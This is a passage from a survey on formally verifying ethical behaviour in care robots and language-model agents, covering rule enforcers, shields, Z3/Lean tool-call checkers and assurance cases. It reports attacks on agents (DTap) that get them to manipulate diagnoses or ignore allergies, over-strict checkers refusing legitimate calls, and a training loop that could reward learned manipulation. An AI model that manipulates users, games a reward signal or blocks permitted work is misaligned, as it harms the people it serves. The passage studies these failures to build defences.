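Sometimes every option breaks a rule, as when the home robot ALMI must report a fire but must not call after a refusal. An enforcer that detects this conflict only during the fire has no good way to resolve it. De Sanctis and colleagues call a system *ethics enforceable* if, after any change of state, some set of obligations would bring it back to acceptable behaviour. Designers need to establish that a system has this property before deployment or provide a fallback.

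Finally, two enforcers can issue conflicting commands. Suppose one closes the door whenever a patient is undressed and another opens it whenever the room reaches 26 °C. Each is correct alone, but together they could open and close the door forever. Checking that SLEEC@run.time never commands the door to both open and close would not prevent this, because the check covers only one enforcer's commands. Designers can send both sets of commands to a single component with fixed priorities, and model check the combination.

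### When doing nothing is harmful

Many machines can stop as a fallback. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. If the dose rate passes a first threshold, the robot slows down. If it passes a second, the robot halts, ignores operators' commands and waits for retrieval. Stopping has a drawback, because someone may have to fetch the robot from a place with high radiation, but nobody depends on the robot while it waits.

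A care robot that halts beside a person on the floor leaves them without help, so its fallback has to do more than stop the robot. The fallback should also work without the component that failed, be acceptable even if the robot has misjudged the situation, and lead to a human taking over. For example, the robot could stop its wheels, keep talking to the person and call the nurse, then call someone else if nobody answers within two minutes. A verifier could check that whenever no ordinary action is permitted, the robot places a call within a minute.

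Rule S5 contains a small fallback of this kind, in which the robot alerts the nurse if it can't wake a sleeping patient within five minutes. The ARI prototype has no time limits, so it would never send that alert.

A fallback that calls a nurse may override a refusal or disclose something private. The people affected should therefore agree in advance which violation is the least bad, perhaps with a short ranking of principles. The fallback must also be rare, since nurses who get a false alarm every hour will start to ignore the alarms.

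### Changing rules after deployment

SLEEC@run.time accepts a new rule model while the robot is running, without changes to the rest of the enforcer. This makes it easy to correct bad rules, but also to introduce them.

Suppose the team adds a rule that the robot should suspend the session and alert the nurse whenever a patient is in pain. If that patient has finished all ten repetitions, rule S2 still orders the next exercise. The rule model runs all its rules in parallel, so the robot would receive both orders. The existing check on the door wouldn't detect this conflict. The team would have to add a similar check for these two orders and rewrite S2.

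What to verify again depends on the change:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A deadline or exception | The whole rule set and every saved scenario |
| A new condition, such as "in pain" | The above, and how the sensors supply the condition |
| A new action | The rule set and scenarios, and whether the robot can perform the action in time |
| A new ranking of principles | The scenarios and the reasoner, unless its proof covers every ranking |

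Abeywickrama and colleagues propose recording which model each claim about a system came from, so that when the system changes, the developers could reopen only the affected claims. So far they have built only the design-time part of this proposal.

Some of the checking could run on the machine. The rule-checking tool that Feng and colleagues used is quick enough for a robot with a laptop's computing power to run while charging. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers on the Care-O-bot project added verification support for users creating new robot behaviours from existing ones. A full proof about the reasoner may take too long to run on board, as it would for the NAO robot.

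Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks before deployment can't be sufficient for agents that change their beliefs and goals. She proposes that agents check themselves at intervals and make repairs, which can include replacing one of their own components. This could catch faults that nobody predicted. But an agent with a false belief may pass its own check, and no consistency check can show that a new rule is the right one. A person should still approve new ethical rules, and the robot should keep the old set until the new one has passed.

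The timing of a switch between rule models also matters. If the robot has been trying to wake a patient for four minutes and the new model starts from its initial state, the robot may lose track of the deadline for alerting the nurse. It should either finish its pending obligations before switching or transfer them to the new model.

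## Verifying systems that learn, including language-model agents

The proofs so far concern rules and programs that people wrote. A trained network instead gets its behaviour from an optimisation procedure that adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, until it does well on a large set of examples. If the network then declines to reveal a patient's diagnosis, nobody can point to a privacy rule among the weights, so a verifier has no rule to check.

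A verifier can still treat the network as a mathematical function, but someone has to specify which outputs are acceptable. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that can recommend something to a user either by presenting the facts or by applying misleading emotional pressure. Their ethical reasoner selects the facts because the pressure violates principles about autonomy and manipulation. But the reasoner receives "manipulates the user" as a yes-or-no input. There is no agreed definition of which strings of words are manipulative, so another component has to classify the messages. As before, a proof about the reasoner doesn't cover that component's mistakes.

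### Small changes to an input

One property that verifiers can state exactly is *local robustness*. Suppose a network *f* gives an image *x* a certain label. The network is robust at *x* if no small change to the pixels alters that label:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Many networks consist largely of units that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A verifier can reason about such a network by considering cases. For example, it might have to prove that the output max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*) stays below 0.3 when the inputs *a* and *b* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each term is at most 0.2, so the output is at most 0.4, but this bound is too weak to prove the property. If *a* ≥ *b*, however, the second term is 0, and otherwise the first is 0. The output is therefore at most 0.2, and the property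 holds.

Splitting on *n* units in this way can produce 2ⁿ cases, another form of state explosion. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 such units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved that many of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They could write down this useful safety rule because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. If the input were a camera image, nobody could write the same rule, because "straight ahead" has no simple definition in pixels.

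Verification tools have since become much more powerful. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, over a thousand times as many. A robustness proof for a large classifier usually covers only one image and others very close to it. It shows that the network gives all these images the same label, but not that the label is correct. If a weapon's network labels a museum as a barracks, a robustness proof would show that it gives the same wrong label when the image is slightly noisy.

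Some fairness properties are better suited to formal verification. If a classifier receives a table of facts about each loan applicant, a verifier can try to prove that two applicants who differ only in race always get the same decision. A proof would cover every possible applicant, but the classifier could still use postcode as a substitute for race.

### Replacing the camera with an error rate

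To prove something about a whole vehicle, a verifier can replace its neural network in the formal model with the network's measured errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller uses those estimates to steer. The researchers ran the network on labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position. They put these frequencies into the formal model, and the model checker PRISM calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway.

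This gives a result about the whole loop of seeing, steering and moving, which no proof about the network alone could give. But the result depends on whether errors in successive looks are independent. Suppose a care robot's network recognises 97% of people lying on the floor, and the robot looks once a minute. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone three times in a row is 0.03³, or 27 in a million. If the network fails because the person is under a blanket, it will probably fail every time, and the chance is close to 3%, about a thousand times higher. The error rates may also have been measured on pictures unlike those the robot will see. A rate measured in daylight shows little about how well the robot will do at night, when people are more likely to trip.

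### Supervisors around learned behaviour

Written rules can also constrain an agent that learned its behaviour by trial and reward. Such an agent typically estimates a long-term value for each action and takes the action with the highest. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a component that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. At each step, the supervisor:

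1. translates the current situation into logical facts
2. uses a theorem prover to work out which duties follow from these facts and the written norms
3. removes the actions that would violate a duty
4. passes the rest to the agent, or picks the least bad violation if nothing is left.

A supervisor that uses a theorem prover to veto an agent's forbidden actions was tested on the game Pac-Man, with a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts although they are worth points. Suppose the agent values eating a ghost at 200, walking past it at 40 and turning back at 35. The supervisor removes the first option, so the agent walks past. The agent doesn't need retraining when the norms change, and the theorem prover can generate an explanation for each veto.

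The supervisor judges one action at a time, so it may let Pac-Man enter a corridor where every later move breaks the norm. A *shield* avoids this by planning ahead. Cano Córdoba treats shielding as a game against the environment, where the shield allows only moves from which the agent can still avoid a violation whatever happens next. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires a formal model of the environment, which the supervisor does not need. His thesis extends shields to delayed observations, since a real car always acts on slightly old information.

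It also introduces *fairness shields*, which override a classifier's decisions to keep groups' outcomes close over a fixed period, while interfering as little as possible. Suppose a bank will assess ten applicants from each of two groups, and the approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the bank has approved eight applicants from the first group and five of the first nine from the second, it must approve the last applicant, however poor the application. A shield that plans ahead can instead intervene earlier, in a case where the classifier was nearly undecided.

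### Language-model agents and their tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools. To cancel a flight, for example, it produces a structured command containing the name of the cancellation tool and a reservation number. These commands are convenient to check formally because, unlike the model's reasoning, they are few, precise and easy to intercept.

Most of the recent experiments use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Much of the policy covers ordinary business matters, but some rules protect people directly, such as those that require the agent to get a customer's consent or forbid it to touch anyone else's account. As *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains, some of the benchmark's tools run any well-formed command, even when the policy forbids the result, so with these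 tools compliance depends entirely on the language model.

Researchers have tried several ways of turning the policy into a check. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compile policy documents into guard code for each tool. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, write the policy as logical formulas and use the solver Z3 to check each tool call against them.

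### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks on Thursday to cancel a flight booked on Monday, and the policy, slightly simplified, allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a tool call. | cancel the reservation |
| Another language model extracts the facts from the conversation and the call. | hours since booking = 72 |
| The checker adds the rule that people prepared in advance. | hours ≤ 24 ⇒ cancellation allowed |
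| Z3 checks whether the rule, the facts and "cancellation allowed" can all be true together. | yes |
| The checker gives its verdict. | the call goes ahead |

Z3 correctly finds no contradiction, but the cancellation breaks the airline's policy. The rule says that bookings made within 24 hours can be cancelled but doesn't cover older ones, so it doesn't contradict "cancellation allowed". Winston and colleagues got this one-sided rule from an automated translation tool. Under the correct rule, "hours ≤ 24 ⇔ cancellation allowed", the rule, the booking's age and "cancellation allowed" are inconsistent, so the checker blocks the call.

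The checker could also test whether the rule and the facts are consistent with the cancellation being *forbidden*, and let the call through only if they are not. The one-sided rule would then do no harm. The checker would block the call after 72 hours, because the rule is consistent with "forbidden", and let it through after 20 hours, because the rule forces "allowed". But a policy consisting only of prohibitions would block everything, because nothing in it proves that an action is allowed.

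Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a system that denies an agent's call unless a rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no data is missing. They wrote it in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and proved that the checking program follows the mathematical meaning of the rules in every case. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it.

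A wrong fact is as damaging as a wrong rule. If a customer falsely claims to have booked this morning and the model that extracts facts records the claim as true, the time since booking is entered as 5 hours and even a correct rule allows the cancellation. LeanGuard therefore takes such facts from the company's database. Consent is harder to establish because it often exists only in the conversation. In their τ²-bench experiments, Sankar and colleagues used a separate language-model call to simulate the screen on which a customer confirms a change. LeanGuard's theorem guarantees only that a confirmation record exists, so it still holds if the customer says "yes, provided the refund goes to my card" and the model records an unconditional yes.

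### Translating the policy

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline's 1,242-word policy. A language model that wrote the formulas directly made syntax errors and used undefined symbols. When they fed Z3's error messages back to the model, the syntax became correct but many rules were missing. A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines and covered around 95% of the policy, according to a language-model judge, but it included the one-sided cancellation rule. The version they finally used needed manual review and correction.

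In *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) count such mistakes. A language model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline, and 29 of them (37%) had structural defects. For the shop, one candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS finds many of these defects without a theorem prover, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the arguments they accept.

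Structural checks can't detect a rule that works but means the wrong thing. The telecoms policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. This replay is much like the scenario properties used for ethical rules, but it uses recorded behaviour instead of invented scenarios.

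Even a proof about the translation may not catch a misinterpreted policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker with a Lean proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof rules out coding errors in the checker, but if the model misinterpreted the policy when it wrote the specification, the checker will contain the same error.

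### Violations before and after

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof step before the agent acts. A language model writes a plan with branches, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the policy. A monitor then checks each call while the agent works, because the agent may depart from the plan or the proof may be incomplete.

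The four systems report these results on τ²-bench:

| System | What the researchers counted | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 check | Share of data-changing calls that were invalid (airline) | about half | 29% |
| NOMOS | Share of data-changing calls that broke a reference rule (airline) | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS | The same (shop) | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| LeanGuard | Forbidden calls that changed data (five language models, three domains) | at least 33 | 0 |
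| Soteria | Violations in 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 0 |

The table cannot be used to rank the systems, because the agents, rules and measures all differ. The evaluations of LeanGuard and Soteria count violations of the same formal rules that the systems enforce, so a working monitor scores zero almost by definition. He et al. sensibly corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, but they found these errors by auditing their results, not through a proof.

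The less perfect figures are more informative. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 came under two clauses that NOMOS had never compiled. When Sankar and colleagues asked a language model to judge whole conversations against the original policy, it flagged 9.7% without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard was in use and giving the agent feedback. The judge made mistakes, but its verdicts also covered requirements that nobody had formalised.

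He and colleagues' results also separate the effect of the proof from that of the monitor. On the airline tasks, adding the proof to an unverified plan reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor to the full system reduced violations to zero with both models. The proof probably did little by itself because the agents were free to ignore their verified plans.

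The plans seem more useful for getting work done. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% when it had no check, although the cost per task rose from about 32 to 80 cents. A plan can also guarantee a future duty, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor that only vetoes calls can't make the agent do.

### False refusals

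A checker that refuses everything prevents every violation, so its wrong refusals matter too. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over successful conversations and examined the 109 calls that NOMOS would have refused. Another language model considered 57 of these acceptable:

- Forty-eight depended on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several announced changes or only the next one.
- Six were correct refusals, according to the records.
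- Three were cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows.

The researchers found one more wrongly refused upgrade that the judge had also misread. This means 4 of the 109 refusals were wrong if each change needs its own "yes", while 52, nearly half, were wrong if one "yes" covers all the changes. No solver can determine which reading is right, so the airline should state which one it means.

The cabin upgrades also show how an independent check can fail. NOMOS had wrongly applied the ban on modifying basic-economy flights to cabin changes as well. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so they matched all 228 of NOMOS's refusals in the full set of airline conversations.

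With LeanGuard and feedback, task success on τ²-bench was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success fell much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where Sankar and colleagues allowed the agent to read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms domain, where legitimate tasks rarely change anything, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A strict check therefore makes an agent much less useful mainly when its job is to make changes.

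One remedy is to correct a refused call instead of just blocking it. LeanGuard can search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it, such as one that sends a refund to the original payment method. In a replay of past refusals, it found such a correction for 88 of the 252 calls whose only fault was a wrong value. Somebody still has to specify which corrections preserve what the customer wanted, and the researchers haven't yet tried correcting calls with a live agent.

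### What an agent says

All of these systems check an agent's tool use, but an agent can also do harm with words. Attacks aimed at the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0% of DTap's customer-service and travel episodes without LeanGuard and in 30.2% with it. In the medical domain, attacks that got the agent to manipulate a diagnosis or ignore an allergy were among those that kept succeeding, because the reply alone can cause the harm.

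This gap is especially serious for machine ethics because lying, manipulation and disclosure of secrets are often just text. An operator can turn some of these into tool calls, for instance by keeping a patient's records behind a tool that requires consent. Without consent, the agent never receives the diagnosis and so can't disclose it. Nothing similar works for emotional pressure, so the operator has to rely on testing or on another learned model as a judge, neither of which gives a proof.

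### Formal properties during training

Drechsler and Plump propose *Formal Raising*, in which formal properties shape a system while it learns. It builds on "model raising", the idea of Aydin and colleagues (2026) that a language model's training should include values from the first stage instead of adding them after the model has acquired its abilities.

Drechsler and Plump's ethical reasoner, with its ranked principles, would take part in the training loop. When it prefers one proposed action to another, the pair becomes a training example. For instance, it might prefer a lie that protects someone's life to a truthful answer. A human teacher settles ties, and the teacher's answers can become further examples. Conflicts and ties can also supply progressively harder exercises. Alternatively, the training objective could include a penalty for violations, though Drechsler and Plump acknowledge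 that it is hard to keep a strict rule strict when it is expressed as a penalty.

Related work already uses formal checks in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld uses the normative supervisor's verdicts as a second objective alongside ordinary reward. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a framework that checks the recorded actions of language-model agents to measure, enforce and train compliance with procedures.

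Training of this kind can make good behaviour more likely but doesn't prove that it will happen. Drechsler and Plump make the same distinction, so they also keep the reasoner in place when the finished system chooses its actions. They consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary language-model internals with current techniques, and suggest instead specifying the parts around the model, such as tool calls, memory operations and safety-critical decisions. LeanGuard and Soteria take a similar approach.

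Drechsler and Plump have built the reasoner but haven't yet trained a system with it. In their manipulation example, the labelling component might fail to recognise one kind of emotional pressure. A fixed system would exploit that error only when the situation arose, but a system in training may be rewarded for it repeatedly and learn to apply that kind of pressure. Anyone who tries Formal Raising should therefore evaluate the result with people or labels that played no part in the training.

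Their proposals for protecting the training process are easier to state precisely. "Only authenticated teachers may change priorities" is a rule about access to a computer system, and verifiers have long experience with such rules.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious programme with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The system could be a trained network that nobody understands, because the certificate concerns the effects of its actions.

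Most objections are about the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson repeats Fetzer's point that proofs are not about the physical world. He adds that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a reliable model of its effects on the human body.

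Supporters reply that a world model can cover a single application rather than the entire world. It doesn't have to be exact, because it can include probabilities and err on the side of caution where people are unsure. Assumption monitors, like those for cars and water tanks, can detect events that the model rules out.

The reply is convincing for systems such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good equations and know the limits of their equipment. It is much weaker for an assistant that talks to people. A conservative model would have to include the possibility that almost any sentence persuades somebody to do something harmful, so no sentence would be certified. Relaxing that assumption would require a theory of persuasion that nobody has.

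Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially led. The 2026 checks on tool calls are far more modest. Soteria, supported by Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation, uses 24 to 41 formulas for each benchmark, and He and colleagues prepared each set in only a few hours. Its "world" consists mainly of databases, files and descriptions of what each tool does.

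LeanGuard's guarantee similarly assumes that the checker receives accurate data and that every consequential call passes through it. An airline can nearly meet both assumptions because it runs the database and decides which tools the agent gets.

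## Using proofs in an assurance case

An airline that relies on a guarantee like LeanGuard's may have to convince someone else that the guarantee's assumptions hold. In safety engineering, that person is an assessor, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety officer, who reads an assurance case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Operators now have to argue for their own measures. If the assessor accepts a proof without asking which part of the argument it supports, the proof can become another item on a list.

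### A worked case for a care robot

Suppose a care provider wants to put the invented care robot into one patient's flat. The top claim might be: *in this flat, the robot decides when to remind the patient and when to call the nurse in a way that the patient, the family and the doctor have good reason to accept.*

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes between arguments that a system is unable to cause harm, that something else keeps it under control, and that it can be trusted. A care robot can cause harm, so its provider has to argue for control or trust. A proof about an enforcer supports an argument for control, and one about the reasoner supports an argument for trust.

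Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The top claim is a *goal*. A *strategy* explains how a goal splits into smaller ones, each eventually supported by evidence, called a *solution*. *Context* boxes state the conditions, for example that the patient lives alone, can speak and has a nurse on call.

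For the care robot, the strategy is to go through everything that has to be right. The list extends a proof's conditions on the rules, the model and the tool:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does a proof support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are right. | Agreement from the patient, family and doctor; conflict checks; scenarios from night staff | In part |
| The reasoner follows the rules. | A model-checking result for the 30-minute limit and the privacy rule | Yes |
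| The formal model is adequate. | Trials that compare the model with the robot, including its slowest responses | No |
| The annotations are true. | Error rates for telling "later" from "no", measured on recordings of similar patients | No |
| The tool is sound. | A second tool; faults planted in the model to see if the tool finds them | No |
| The software is unchanged. | A digital fingerprint of the installed program and its rules | No |

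The proof directly supports only the claim about the reasoner. Formal checks can also show that the rules don't conflict, but not that they are the rules people ought to want. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their consequence engine, whose language relies on someone else having already settled the ethical priorities.

Even the claim about the reasoner doesn't follow from the tool's output alone. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes what was measured from what is useful to know. The measured claim might be that the model checker reported success on a certain formula for version 2.1 of the reasoner. The useful claim is that the reasoner never leaves a missed dose unreported for more than 30 minutes. The provider has to justify the step from the first claim to the second by showing that the formula expresses the 30-minute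 limit and doesn't pass for some trivial reason.

To judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby use measures such as

log( P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ).

The likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a correct reasoner would certainly pass the check and a faulty one would pass one time in a hundred. The ratio is 100 and its base-10 logarithm is 2, so passing is strong evidence that the reasoner is correct. But every reasoner passes if the formula is like those printed in the NAO study, which refer to a belief the program never holds. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so passing is no evidence that the reasoner is correct.

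Failed checks also belong in the case. Calinescu and colleagues give an example for the home robot ALMI, in which engineers accidentally make it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. A person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The verification tool finds a run in which five minutes pass before the robot calls for help, although the rule allows four. The counterexample, the corrected design and the repeated check together show an assessor that the check can detect a real fault, which a record of successful checks alone would not show.

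### Adding up the doubts

Some engineers put numbers on an assurance case. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the probability that it is true, in the assessor's judgement. If the top claim follows from *n* sub-claims, then

doubt(top claim) ≤ doubt(sub-claim 1) + … + doubt(sub-claim *n*),

with a maximum of 1. This holds however the sub-claims depend on each other, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false.

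As an invented example, suppose an assessor has 5% doubt about the rules, 10% about the formal model, 3% about the annotations and 0.1% about the tool. The assessor treats the remaining doubt about the reasoner as zero, because the proof covers every case in the formal model and the table already counts doubt about the model and the tool. The fingerprint makes doubt about the software negligible.

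| Situation | Calculation | Bound on total doubt |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 + 10 + 3 + 0.1 | 18.1% |
| The tool is perfect | 5 + 10 + 3 + 0 | 18.0% |
| Trials halve the doubt about the formal model | 5 + 5 + 3 + 0.1 | 13.1% |
| The proof is unfinished, and testing leaves a 15% doubt about the reasoner | 5 + 10 + 3 + 0.1 + 15 | 33.1% |

A better proof therefore hardly changes the total. A year spent developing a verified model checker would gain a tenth of a percentage point, while trials in the flat might gain five points. But the last row shows that the original proof was worth having, because without it the doubt about the reasoner would have been the largest.

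The bound is fairly tight here. If the possible errors are independent, the probability that all the sub-claims are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.999, or about 82.9%, so the total doubt is 17.1%. The chance that some sub-claim is false can't be lower than the largest single doubt, 10%.

### What the numbers mean

The 18.1% is an upper limit on the assessor's doubt about the argument, not the share of days on which the robot will treat the patient badly. If the assessor is wrong about the formal model, the robot may still behave well every day by luck, or it may fail every time the patient is tired. The figure also doesn't account for severity, so a late reminder counts the same as a failure to call an ambulance.

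Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), mention that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. This failure rate is not comparable with a doubt of 18.1%, because they are different quantities. Even a smaller doubt would not show that a care robot is safer than an aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use. The total grows as an argument gets larger, and it takes little account of why a claim has several sub-claims. Suppose two independent methods each show that the robot recognises refusals, and either would be enough on its own. If each method leaves a doubt of 10%, the sum is 20%, so adding the second method appears to increase the doubt. But the probability that both methods are wrong is only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby's new approach uses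 different formulas for different kinds of argument and keeps the sum for some of them. The sum seems to suit the care robot's case, because each sub-claim covers a different way for the argument to fail and none can replace another.

Graydon and Holloway object to such calculations more generally. They examined 12 proposals for computing confidence and, for nine of them, found counterexamples in which the method gave an implausible result. Only two of the 12 came with any empirical assessment. Most proponents just worked through an example with a plausible answer, which doesn't show that the method would be reliable for anyone else.

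Denney, Pai and Habli propose a weighted average. In their example, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a flawless proof of a specification that is certainly wrong would still give 50% confidence. This is a serious flaw for machine ethics, where the specification is often the weak point. Adding the doubts together avoids this flaw, because 100% doubt about the specification already brings the total to 100%.

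The inputs can be unreliable even when the formula is right. If one assessor puts the doubt about the formal model at 2% and another at 30%, their bounds are 10.1% and 38.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can also be misleading. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people disagreed about how likely success was when it was described in an assessment as a "fair chance".

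Numbers are most useful for deciding what to do next. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), suggests entering deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, to learn which sub-claims affect the result most. Graydon and Holloway's objection is much weaker against this use, because nobody has to believe the total. But it is decisive against a rule such as "approve the robot if total doubt is below 20%", at least until someone shows that assessors who follow the rule make good decisions.

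### The ethics assurance argument

The care robot's top claim concerns only its decisions about reminders and calls. Even if the robot made all these decisions well, introducing it could still be bad, for instance if the care provider used it as a reason to cut the nurse's visits. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out a template for arguing that the whole use of a system is ethically acceptable, by which they mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

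Porter and colleagues draw on four principles from medical ethics, with transparency as a supporting fifth. The argument proceeds as follows:

1. For each group that should benefit, identify the benefits, how likely they are and how much they matter to that group.
2. For each group at risk, identify the possible harms, how likely and how severe they are, and how to manage them. Harms include stress, discrimination and loss of privacy as well as injury.
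3. For each group whose choices the system affects, show that it doesn't unduly pressure or deceive them, that it responds to considerations they would endorse, that they have given informed consent, and that they can stop it.
4. Put the results side by side and consider whether the distribution is fair.

One example is a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The service must not put pedestrians at risk without benefiting them, and human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs need some benefit or compensation. A passenger travelling alone at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, so the designers have to find out what matters to passengers. In the last step, representatives of the affected groups and experts from several disciplines discuss possible changes until all of them can endorse the result without unpalatable compromises. They might agree, for example,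 that the council must publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.

The table applies this argument to the care robot and shows where formal methods can help:

| Part of the argument | A question about the care robot | What formal methods can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Does the patient miss fewer doses? | Very little, since only a trial can show this |
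| Harms | How often will the robot fail to call when it should? | A proof that certain failures can't happen in the formal model, or a probability calculated from measured error rates |
| Autonomy | Did the patient agree to the calls, and can they stop the robot? | A proof that the robot never shares data without recorded consent and always obeys a stop command |
| Fairness | Does the night nurse get more work and no relief? | A check that the robot treats similar patients alike, but nothing about the nurse |
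| Transparency | Can the family find out why the robot called? | Readable rules and a record of which one applied |

Formal methods are most useful for the parts of the argument about harms and autonomy, and even there they cover only what someone can define precisely. A verifier can prove that consent comes before disclosure, but not that the patient understood the question. Porter and colleagues warn against turning the argument into an algorithm or checklist, because it is meant to support human judgement.

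The argument sets a high standard that would be difficult to apply. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm, constraints on autonomy or the importance of a benefit. They also leave open whom to count as affected, which could include the miners who extract a robot's raw materials, or future generations. Their example is imaginary, so it offers no evidence that the procedure would lead to better decisions than a simpler one.

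*E-LENS* (2025) instead starts from the ethical concerns of a system's users and builds the case with System Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method for finding hazards. That should make the case more manageable, but it could be easier to overlook people who are affected but aren't users, such as the night nurse's other patients.

### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes a machine at one moment, so after a software update some of its evidence may apply only to the old version. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a literature review which found that developers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, and that this is costly and error-prone. Their own 2025 work links formal verification to an assurance case that software can partly update.

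The case study is the illustrative nuclear robot that slows down and then halts as radiation rises. It visits four waypoints in order, must avoid forbidden zones and ends its mission if the battery runs low. Abeywickrama and colleagues use two kinds of formal model:

- They describe the controllers in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and check them with the model checker FDR4. The checks concern matters such as the order of the waypoints and the speed after each radiation reading.
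- They describe the mission's chance events for PRISM, which can calculate the probability of success or the expected number of moves. They list 17 properties.

Using a formal model with 209 states, FDR4 confirmed that the safety controller never gets stuck and always responds predictably. Another check requires that the first speed command after a critical reading is "stop". It compares only the order of events, so a controller that froze after the reading would also pass. An assessor needs both this result and the proof that the controller never gets stuck, which rules out freezing.

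A new plugin called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM and rewrites part of the assurance case whenever a developer saves a file of PRISM properties. Each property becomes a sub-claim, with its formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. Developers can then view and edit the argument in AdvoCATE, an existing tool for assurance cases. They still have to manually link the FDR4 results and add the labels that would later connect a claim to a monitor.

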